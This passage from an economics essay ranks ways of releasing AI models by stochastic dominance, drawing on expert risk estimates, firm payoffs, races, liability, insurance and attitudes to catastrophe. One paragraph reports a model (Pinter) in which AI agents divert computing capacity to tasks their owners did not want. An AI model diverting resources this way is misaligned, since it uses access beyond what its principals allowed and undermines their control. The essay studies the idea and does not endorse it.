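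Testing for second-order dominance requires more than λ and ξ, because a rare large loss and a more frequent smaller one can have the same expected value. Underwriters would have to estimate a distribution of losses for each scenario. Those estimates would still omit catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues' method gives at best part of a path's catastrophe tail. It also does not cover AI's net benefits.

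### What experts and forecasters estimate

Another substitute for frequencies is expert judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and once assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

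A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. If current practices continue, the average probability of a catastrophe is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It is highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

Other estimates are often much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts forecasts from a group of experts with the view of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The table also includes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise that Saeri and colleagues cite.

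| Source of estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, current practices | catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | by 2030 | 21.5% |
| Delphi experts, pragmatic efforts | catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | by 2030 | 12% |
| Experts cited by the institute | AI-related catastrophe | by 2030 | 0.3% |
| Experts cited by the institute | AI-related catastrophe | by 2050 | 2% |
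| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | human extinction from AI | this century | about 3% |
| Dario Amodei | human extinction | next few decades | 25% |

Some of this spread comes from definitions. A loss of slightly more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, while one of the forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues compare it with required 800 million deaths. The tournaments' figures for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The choice of experts may also matter. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters do.

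In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a single number for the probability of doom. His example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The Delphi answers are more useful for a dominance test because they cover several levels of harm. But the levels are only ranked, with no agreed distances between them, so they can support a test for first-order dominance but not for second-order dominance. The top level also includes both a disaster that kills a million people and human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the part of the distribution that matters most for comparing A with B or C.

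Some surveys ask about policy directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a preference between paths, but dominance requires unanimity, and respondents may have had quite different outcomes in mind.

### Thresholds and safety cases

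Developers' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Carpenter and colleagues discuss the "if-then" commitments proposed by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. If a model shows a specified dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must respond as it agreed to in advance, for example by shutting the model down. Such a commitment does not require anyone to estimate a distribution of outcomes.

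A capability threshold also applies to a model, so if A, B and C are three ways of releasing the same model, all three fall on the same side of the threshold. The framework could then rank them only by the safeguards it requires for each type of release, and that ranking would still require evidence of how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can address a specific path, but showing that the path's risk is acceptably low gives at most an upper bound on that risk. Suppose a developer shows that A's chance of catastrophe is below 2% and B's is below 3%. The actual figures could be 1.9% for A and 0.5% for B, so the bounds do not rank the paths. A safety case would have to compare the paths directly to rank them.

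### Why a difference is easier to defend

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree about which of two paths is more dangerous. The Delphi experts gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, but on average they expected less severe harm from each of the 24 risks if organisations and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce them. An expert who is too pessimistic about one scenario is probably too pessimistic about the other, so comparing the two cancels part of the error. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Saeri and colleagues defined one scenario by its efforts to reduce risk. They also note that the risks with the highest initial estimates had the most room to fall.

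Evaluators can use the same principle by testing both paths on the same cases. Suppose they could simulate whole releases, with A failing in 1% of cases and B in 2%. With separate samples, they would need about 2,300 trials of each path for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they ran both paths on the same cases, and B failed whenever A did, they would need only about 800 cases.

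A dominates B only if B's extra risk is at least one percentage point, so detecting a difference is not enough to show dominance. If the true gap is exactly one point, even a very large sample will rarely show with 95% confidence that the gap is at least that large.

A regulator might also be able to compare the paths by reasoning about how each could fail. Suppose that B publishes a model's weights, while A offers the same model through a service that the developer can shut down. Underwriters could estimate how much more likely B makes each catastrophe scenario. Catastrophes that nobody has imagined would make both paths' estimated risks too low, but the estimated gap would still be a lower bound if those catastrophes are at least as likely on B as on A. This condition could fail if publishing the weights helped people defend themselves against attacks that A would not prevent.

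Some experiments measure how much a model adds to existing dangers. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 study from the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The finding does not apply to today's much more capable models, but researchers could use the same design to compare two ways of releasing a model.

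Forecasters can also estimate differences in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses a group of AI models to forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear whether they can make good conditional forecasts.

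Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the effect of choosing a path. Suppose half of all systems have a flaw that causes a catastrophe in 4% of fast releases and 2% of slow ones, while the rest are safe. If developers recognise the flaw and release flawed systems slowly and safe ones quickly, catastrophes will follow only slow releases. A forecaster could predict this correctly, and a regulator could wrongly conclude from the forecast that releasing a flawed system quickly makes it safer.

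A regulator who knows the ratio between two risks still needs to know their level. Evidence that B doubles A's risk of catastrophe would show a gap of at least one percentage point if A's risk is 25%, but not if it is 0.3%. The expert estimates do not settle which figure is closer to the truth.

The regulator also needs evidence about the benefits, because the ranking of A and B depends on how likely B's exceptional success is. Neither the Delphi study nor the scenario method estimates the chance of that success, so they cannot establish the ranking even if their risk estimates are right. The evidence is more likely to be sufficient when the riskier path offers little extra benefit, as with the careless version of A, because the regulator then only has to show that the riskier path adds ways to fail.

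## From social outcomes to the developer's own payoff

Companies base release decisions partly, and often mainly, on how a release will affect them. Outcomes must therefore be measured by the firm's payoff, the money it gains or loses, as well as by social benefit. In the basic case, one unit of money corresponds to one unit of social benefit.

### Changing the scale

Let g(x) be the firm's payoff in money when the social outcome is x. B's social benefit is a mean-preserving spread of A's, obtained by adding gambles with a mean of zero. The firm's payoff under B need not be a mean-preserving spread of its payoff under A, because the mean can change. If g is convex, meaning that each further unit of social benefit brings the firm at least as much money as the one before, then by Jensen's inequality the firm's mean payoff is at least as high under B as under A. If g is concave, it is at most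 as high.

If the firm's payoff g(x) is an increasing, concave function of social benefit x, A still second-order dominates B when outcomes are measured by that payoff. A risk-averse firm with utility function u evaluates outcomes by u(g(x)), which is also increasing and concave in x, and A has at least as high an expected value as B for every such function. Linear payoffs are included, so a risk-averse firm that receives a tenth of every gain and bears a tenth of every loss will not prefer B. If g is convex and gives B the higher mean payoff, A no longer dominates. If A first-order dominates B in social benefit, it also does so in payoff for any increasing g.

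A firm whose gains stopped at 400 would have a concave payoff. It would make 188 on average under A and 178 under B, and A would first-order dominate B. Firms more often have a limit on their losses, which makes the payoff convex.

### Limited liability

Suppose the firm's losses stop at 0, so that a catastrophe costs it no more than an unsuccessful launch. The three paths then have these payoffs:

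| Path | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.5% | – | 49.5% | – | 198 |
| B | 50.5% | – | 44.5% | 5% | 208 |
| C | 2% | 92% | 6% | – | 208 |

B now first-order dominates A, so every firm that prefers more money chooses B, the path that every risk-averse evaluator of social benefit rejects. A firm can make this choice without being reckless or misjudging the risk.

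C second-order dominates the other two on this scale. Risk-averse people who judge by social benefit disagree about whether A or C is better, but risk-averse firms that face no losses all choose C because it almost always pays them something.

The careless release from the first section, which only adds a percentage point of catastrophe risk to A, gives the firm the same payoffs as A, so the firm will choose it if that saves any money on safety. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such savings are growing. In their model, the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of having people check it does not, and it becomes profitable to deploy unverified systems whose risks fall on society.

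Most firms have something to lose. If losses stop at −K instead of 0, B's expected advantage to the firm is

208 − 0.02K − (198 − 0.01K) = 10 − 0.01K.

This disappears only when K reaches 1000, the full social loss. For any K between 0 and 1000, B has the higher mean payoff but is also more likely to give the worst result, so neither path dominates the other and the choice depends on the firm's utility function.

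At K = 100, the firm chooses A only if it values a unit of money between −100 and 0 more than ten times as much as a unit between 400 and 600. With exponential utility, that requires α above about 0.0042. Such a firm would take a sure 124 over an even chance of 0 or 400, which is very cautious for a company. With α = 0.003, the firm chooses B.

Firms also capture only part of the benefit they create. Let L be the firm's loss in a catastrophe and d the extra profit it makes from an exceptional success compared with an ordinary one. A second-order dominates B for the firm exactly when 0.01L ≥ 0.05d, which simplifies to L ≥ 5d. L must therefore be at least 1000 if the firm captures all the gains (d = 200), but only 100 if it captures a tenth of them (d = 20).

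Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate everyone it harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. Both are now much larger, so a $20 billion liability threatens them less.

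But a catastrophe could cost far more than that. If it did $2 trillion of damage, a firm that could pay only $20 billion would bear 1% of the loss. K would then be 10, and B would keep 9.9 of its 10-unit advantage.

### The option to stop

A developer who can abandon a project also has a convex payoff, because stopping limits losses but not gains. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) studies this for a firm deciding whether to adopt AI in its own business. The firm can deploy now, run a pilot or wait. Its surplus in each period is its own capability k multiplied by the capability m of the best available AI. Deployment has an irrecoverable cost I.

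A firm that waits will see next period's AI capability, M, and deploy only if that is profitable. A pilot costs p and raises the firm's own capability by ℓ before the same decision. With δ as the discount factor,

value of waiting = δ × E[max(kM − I, 0)],

value of a pilot = −p + δ × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)].

Both expressions are convex in M, so a mean-preserving spread in M can raise but never lower them. The value of deploying now depends only on the mean of M, because a firm that has already committed bears bad results as well as good ones.

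The table applies Tewari's baseline figures to two simple cases in which M has a mean of 1.8. A system deployed now captures a fifth of later progress in AI.

| Future capability M | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 for certain | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 or 2.6, with equal probability | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Faster expected progress can also make a firm delay full deployment if the system it would install today could benefit only a little from later AI models. The firm in Tewari's model is risk-neutral, and the model represents competition only as a fixed cost of delay, without rivals who respond.

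The option to stop and limited liability both limit a firm's losses, but stopping in time prevents the harm, while bankruptcy leaves the victims to bear it. Suppose the developer can halt B in time to prevent half of its catastrophes, and the outcome in those cases is 0 instead. B's catastrophe risk falls to 1%, and if A has no such option, B first-order dominates A even in social benefit. If the developer can halt both paths equally well, the gap between their risks halves and the paths are unranked.

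The option to stop may exist only on the more cautious path. If A is a service that the developer can shut down and B is a public release of the model's weights, this option widens the gap in A's favour. A pilot that could itself trigger the catastrophe does not have the limited downside that Tewari assumes.

### Races and shared catastrophes

Trout thinks the race for market share distorts the AI industry more than limited assets do, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash.

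A race can make a spread attractive to a developer who is behind, because the winner's prize is much larger than the runner-up's. Suppose a rival's system will score 100 on some measure of capability and the best system takes the whole market. A developer certain to score 90 gets nothing, but with an even chance of 70 or 110 it would win half the time. A developer certain to score 110 already wins, and a spread to an even chance of 90 or 130 would halve its chance of winning.

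Competition can also cancel out the cost of a catastrophe, even for developers who would suffer it in full. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this in a model that dates from December 2025. Two risk-neutral players race to deploy AGI. It is worth V to the player who deploys first, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each player loses D, whichever of them deployed it. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

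deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I,

coming second: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and each player wants to go first whenever V is above I/π.

Suppose I is 10, D is 1000 and π is 90%. Each player wants to go first if V is above about 11, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above about 122. A planner who counts both players' losses would wait until V is above 233. Doubling D raises the last two thresholds to 233 and 456 but leaves the first at 11. The range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", therefore widens as the catastrophe gets worse. For the same reason, Tan expects a limited disaster to slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

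This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a player holds back, the rival deploys at once and with the same chance of safety. If nobody deployed, the payoff from waiting would be 0 and the catastrophe would count in full. Safety also improves with research time in the model, but the comparison leaves out any extra time that holding back might allow. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the value of the first-mover advantage. That study covers the choice to enter a race, while Tan's players are already in one.

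Firms can neglect a shared risk even when they are not racing. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners did not want. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Each investor takes the probability of that loss as given, since one firm's capacity barely affects it. A one-sector economy can therefore end up with too much AI capacity, and under Pinter's conditions a small coordinated cut makes people better off.

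### The argument from rivals

Developers often defend a risky release by pointing to what others would do. If a less careful rival would take the developer's place, holding back does not produce the outcomes of A. The developer has to compare the world where it releases with the world where it does not, and the second may be more dangerous.

Suppose the developer can release B, or hold back by following A. If it holds back, there is a probability r that a rival pre-empts it with a release like B but with a 3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%. In units of social benefit, the comparison is:

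| r | Catastrophe risk if the developer holds back | Mean if it holds back | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 188 | holding back second-order dominates B |
| 25% | 1.5% | 185.5 | unranked |
| 50% | 2% | 183 | B first-order dominates holding back |
| 100% | 3% | 178 | B first-order dominates holding back |

The argument is therefore valid under some assumptions, even for someone who cares only about society. If r is positive, the agreement against B no longer holds, and if r is at least 50%, everyone who prefers more social benefit chooses B.

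Anthropic made a version of the argument in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), the company said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports a stronger warning that stopping alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on.

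Only the stronger warning supports releasing B. Suppose the rival will release its system whatever the developer does, and a catastrophe from that system would wipe out anything the developer achieved. This mixes the same 3% chance of −1000 into both A and B. A still second-order dominates B, because mixing the same prospect into both paths in the same proportion cannot reverse the ranking. Releasing B just adds its own danger to the rival's. The argument for B works only if releasing it keeps the rival's system off the market or makes the rival more careful.

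The rival also has to be more dangerous than the developer. If the rival's release would be the same as B, holding back leads to a mixture of A and B, which dominates B for any r below 100%. Tan calls the extra incentive from believing oneself safer the "saviour premium", which equals D × (π_self − π_rival). If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%, and D is 1000, the premium is 100. With a deployment cost of 10, that developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A developer that fears catastrophe more has a larger premium and deploys sooner.

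Two developers can each believe that the other is the dangerous one, but they cannot both be right. If both act on the belief, society gets B or something worse, although each would have preferred A if the other had also held back. Both also have a commercial interest in the belief, so their statements are weak evidence for it.

The value of r also depends on regulation. A regulator who can bind every developer reduces it to 0, and A dominates again. The argument from rivals can therefore justify one company's decision to go ahead, but it gives no reason to oppose a rule that applies to all companies. The argument remains relevant for a national regulator whose rules do not bind foreign developers.

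Anthropic proposes joint action. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports the company's view that a real pause would need several major developers in several countries, most notably the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, contrast this with OpenAI's position that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules. Both companies say that no single developer should set the pace of development, but neither commits in its statement to holding back in the meantime.

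Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Verification would help while every rival is known to be far from deployment, since a leader could then take its time. It could do harm when a rival is close, because a developer who sees that the rival is about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

### Making the firm pay

Liability law is meant to align the firm's ranking with society's by raising L, the firm's loss in a catastrophe. A firm that expects to pay at least 5d, and has the money to do so, has no reason to prefer B. The regulator does not need to estimate probabilities for this, because the firm can weigh the risks itself.

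Reducing d also helps. Tan proposes sharing the prize, for example through a windfall clause, in which a developer agrees in advance to give away part of any very large profit. If the clause took half of the extra profit from an exceptional success, the necessary liability would fall from 1000 to 500. For the players in Tan's race to wait as long as the planner would, the runner-up would have to receive about 48% of the prize, using the figures above. A winner would be reluctant to hand over that much, and a government would find it hard to collect from a developer with the decisive power Tan assumes.

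Compulsory insurance can make up for a firm's lack of assets, but only if the premium depends on the path. Suppose an insurer covers the full loss of 1000 and charges the expected cost, which is 10 for A and 20 for B. The firm's mean payoff is then 188 on both paths, and B is again a mean-preserving spread of A, this time in money, so every risk-averse firm finds A at least as good as B. If the insurer charges 15 for either path, the firm again has nothing to lose, and B first-order dominates A.

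Trout discusses an objection to such premiums by the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who expect insurers to struggle to price the risks of individual AI companies. Trout replies that even rough premiums, based on a company's size and the sectors it serves, would discourage excessive activity. But if A and B are two ways of releasing the same model to the same customers, a rough premium is the same for both, so it does not favour A.

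Insurers can also refuse cover to firms that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends a mandate designed to encourage this:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to named catastrophic risks.
- Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.
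- Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge the parent company.

Trout expects ordinary insurers not to offer cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk. The nuclear industry has both arrangements, and one of its insurers has its own engineers inspect power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find.

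A $2 billion policy covers a thousandth of a $2 trillion loss, so even a perfectly accurate premium would be only 0.01 units higher for B than for A. The difference needs to be 10 units. Almost all of the mandate's effect on this choice would have to come from inspections, safety research and conditions of cover.

The insurance market is still far from providing this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), by a group from insurers, universities and AI companies, reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies without being priced, and that insurers are starting to exclude it. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause very many claims at once. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. For dangers to society as a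 whole, they suggest a dedicated mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

Tan would require developers to post capital before deployment. In the model, the first player to deploy waits as long as the planner would if they face a penalty of 2D should the system prove unsafe. The penalty is doubled because two players suffer the loss. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but notes that a smaller deposit still discourages early deployment. The smaller deposit might not be enough if a player considers defeat worse than losing it.

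The deposit could be much smaller if the developer forfeited it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan describes this arrangement in words, but the formula multiplies the penalty by the probability of a catastrophe. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D is enough. When D is 1000 and π is 90%, that is 200 instead of 2000.

Charging the firm before the release also works for A and B. Suppose a firm that bears no losses pays a fee of 10 for B and nothing for A. Its mean payoff is then 198 on both paths, and A second-order dominates B for the firm as it does for society. The fee is a hundredth of the loss, so a firm can afford it even if it could never pay for the catastrophe. Trout similarly suggests that, for disasters no insurer will cover, the government could charge developers premiums based on the risk and spend the money on safety.

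However, charges on AI can have side effects. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector makes people better off, but a charge in the other makes them worse off because it changes prices and what AI agents do elsewhere. Paying for more verification does not always help either, but moving some spending from capacity to verification can.

If the catastrophe were human extinction, no court or insurer would be left to collect or pay, so fees and certain forfeiture are the only remedies here that could still affect a developer's payoff. But they require the regulator to estimate how much riskier B is. If the regulator believes the gap is half a percentage point and charges 5 instead of 10, a firm with linear utility and nothing to lose will still choose B.

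## Applying the ordering to society as a whole

A firm's payoff is money, but society's outcome is what happens to billions of people. The benefit scale for A, B and C combines all these people's gains and losses into one number. That number could be based on total consumption, the number of deaths or total welfare, and a release can widen the spread of possible values for one of these without widening it for the others.

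### Consumption, deaths and welfare

Suppose the scale measures total consumption. The difference in expected utility between A and B was 10(s₁ − s₃), where s₁ is the value of a unit lost in a catastrophe and s₃ the value of a unit gained in an exceptional success. If everyone is risk-averse and takes an equal share of every gain and loss, s₁ is at least as large as s₃, and a regulator who adds up people's utilities finds A at least as good as B. But the extra units in an exceptional success might go to poor people, who get twice as much utility from each unit as the people who would bear the catastrophe. Then s₃ is twice s₁, and the regulator prefers B even though everyone is risk-averse.

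If the scale measures total welfare, meaning the sum of everyone's utilities, the figures already reflect how much each unit of consumption is worth to the person who gets it. A regulator who maximises expected total welfare has a linear utility function on this scale, and so is indifferent between A and B. The regulator strictly prefers A only if they dislike spreads in total welfare itself.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) points out that economic models of climate catastrophe usually treat society as one representative consumer, and so assume that society dislikes spreads in total consumption just as a person would. The paper looks instead at spreads in the number of deaths, which a one-consumer model leaves out.

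### Certain deaths or a chance of extinction

Take a world of 8 billion people and two options:

- the certain loss, in which a randomly chosen 1% of people die;
- the extinction gamble, in which everyone dies with probability 1% and otherwise nobody does.

Expected deaths are 80 million either way, and each person's risk of dying is 1%. The certain loss has no spread, so the extinction gamble is a mean-preserving spread of it. Anyone who applies a concave function to the number of deaths finds the certain loss at least as good.

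A utilitarian, who adds up individual expected utilities, is indifferent between the two options. Each person has a 99% chance of living under either option, so the sum is the same.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that this indifference follows from two assumptions. The first is that the planner maximises the expected value of some social utility function. The second is that the planner obeys the Pareto principle, which requires following people's expected utilities whenever they all agree. In the version of the theorem given in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009), social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

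Two people are enough to see why. Let W(a, b) be social utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with 1 for living and 0 for dying. A fair coin could decide whether both live or both die, or it could decide which one of them lives. Ann and Bob each have an even chance in both cases, so they are indifferent and the planner must be too:

½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

Rearranging gives W(1, 1) − W(0, 1) = W(1, 0) − W(0, 0). Saving Ann is worth the same whether Bob lives or dies, so W is the sum of separate contributions from each of them. A planner who gives extra weight to deaths that happen together must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

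Jones acknowledges that the planner in his models of growth and extinction gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. He adds that many people instinctively do, which could justify accepting less risk from AI.

He compares a 10% chance of extinction with the deaths of 10% of the population in every period. If the birth rate is fixed, these deaths reduce the expected size of later generations by as much as the extinction risk does. A single loss of 1% of the population is different because humanity can recover from it.

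The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why recovery matters by comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, quantifies the comparison. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future would contain 10 billion billion years of human life. If a war killed 99% of people and the population recovered within a thousand years, fewer than 8,000 billion of those years would be lost. If the war killed the last 1% as well, the loss would be more than a million times as large.

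On the same assumptions, the extinction gamble has an expected loss of 100 million billion years of life. The certain loss removes at most 80 billion, even if nobody replaces the 80 million people lost for a thousand years. The gamble now has a much lower mean, so it is no longer a mean-preserving spread of the certain loss. A utilitarian who counts all these years would choose the certain loss over any extinction risk above about 1 in 125 million, even with no aversion to spreads.

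Discounting greatly reduces the difference. Suppose the planner discounts future years of life by 2% a year, the population would otherwise stay at 8 billion, and new people replace the missing 80 million after 30 years. The extinction gamble is then only a little over twice as bad as the certain loss.

### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion by second-order dominance. One distribution of deaths D is more catastrophic than another, D′, if

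E[f(D)] ≤ E[f(D′)] for every concave function f.

As in Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem, the two distributions must have the same mean. A catastrophe-averse person prefers D′, a catastrophe-accepting person prefers D, and a catastrophe-neutral person is indifferent.

Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the definition with the US president and vice-president, who do not travel together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, flying together means a 1% chance that both die. Flying separately means a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, and flying separately is the catastrophe-averse choice. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, because this nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will be left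 to grieve for the others. Many people would agree with both choices, so their attitude to spreads depends on who might die.

Rheinberger and Treich review surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, 3 show catastrophe aversion and 3 are mixed.

One of the three results in favour of aversion comes from a question similar to the choice between the certain loss and the extinction gamble. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group to die for certain or for everyone in the group to face an independent risk with the same expected number of deaths. In a group of 100, an independent risk of 1% for each person gives a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of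 the 118 people questioned preferred the certain death. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. There is enough serum to cut everyone's risk to 10%, or to cut the risk of 50 northerners to 5% and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both policies lead to 10 expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because the number of deaths varies more with equal doses. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small to notice. The participants also said which policy was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. The result is therefore much better evidence that people prefer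 fairness than that they prefer more variation in the number of deaths.

For more direct evidence, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people in a study of the London Underground whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Blame may be part of the reason. In a later study of road safety by Rheinberger, participants blamed the authorities for repeated small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance. They also gave more weight to how often accidents happened than to how many people each one killed.

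The type of hazard also matters. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when people considered nuclear accidents, which are rare, frightening and outside an individual's control. An AI catastrophe resembles a nuclear accident more than a road accident in these respects, so the road studies may be a poor guide to what people want from AI regulation.

Even the wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In a question by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of respondents chose the certain result when the question gave the number of people saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described the same programmes by the number who would die. James Druckman later gave both numbers at once, and 43%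 chose the certain result, about midway between his results for the two separate wordings.

All these choices are hypothetical, and few participants had ever had to think like a social planner. Most of the questions involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. The largest number, 200 million, comes from a set of problems by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Each problem has 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400, and 200 for certain. Rheinberger and Treich count the answers to these as catastrophe acceptance too. But people may find it hard to tell such large numbers apart emotionally, and 200 million deaths would not end humanity. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about extinction, though they are reasonable evidence against assuming that the public is catastrophe-averse about ordinary accidents.

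### The case for weighting large losses more heavily

A planner can be catastrophe-averse by applying a concave function to society's total. Suppose the planner maximises the expected square root of the share of people who survive. The certain loss has a value of √0.99, or about 0.995, and the extinction gamble has a value of 0.99. For this planner, the certain loss is only about as bad as a 0.5% chance that everyone dies.

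Sunstein defends giving extra weight to large losses. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200, because it could destroy institutions that the survivors depend on. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, gives a small-scale example in which Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village. Losing either of them is a tragedy, but losing both is a catastrophe for everyone there.

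In this example, a utilitarian can prefer losing exactly one doctor without being averse to spreads in welfare. Suppose each doctor's death reduces welfare by 1 unit, and losing both reduces it by another 3. An even chance of losing both or neither then has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 1 for losing exactly one. A regulator who included the damage to the village in the benefit scale and then applied a concave function to account for the same damage would count it twice.

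Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life, so it is catastrophe-neutral. Some European regulators also limit how often accidents may kill d or more people, with the limit proportional to 1/d^γ. Accidents that kill at least ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if γ = 1, and a hundred times as rare if γ = 2. Rheinberger and Treich interpret γ = 2 as catastrophe aversion.

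Such a limit can still reject the less catastrophic of two risks. Suppose γ = 2 and the limit for accidents with at least one death is one a year. An activity that causes one accident killing ten people and another killing six each century passes. An activity that kills eight people twice a century fails, because the limit for accidents with eight or more deaths is about 1.6 a century. Both activities have the same expected deaths, 16 a century, but the second has the smaller spread. Rheinberger and Treich object that rules of this kind lack a theoretical foundation.

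They also study how much a planner should spend to make a disaster less harmful. In their model, a catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a utilitarian. But making the risk more catastrophic does not always raise spending, because the effect depends on the third derivative of the planner's function, as prudence does.

### Equity against catastrophe avoidance

A catastrophe-averse planner may have to overrule everyone. Suppose the choice is between losing 1% of the population for certain and a 0.8% chance of extinction. If each person is equally likely to be among the 1%, anyone who cares only about their own survival prefers the gamble, which lowers their risk of dying from 1% to 0.8%. But a planner who maximizes the expected square root of the share surviving chooses the certain loss.

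Catastrophe avoidance can also conflict with sharing risks fairly, as Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk*. Let Ann and Bob have independent risks of dying, p and q, and let v(k) be the planner's utility when k people die. The planner's expected utility is

v(0) + (p + q)[v(1) − v(0)] + pq[v(0) − 2v(1) + v(2)].

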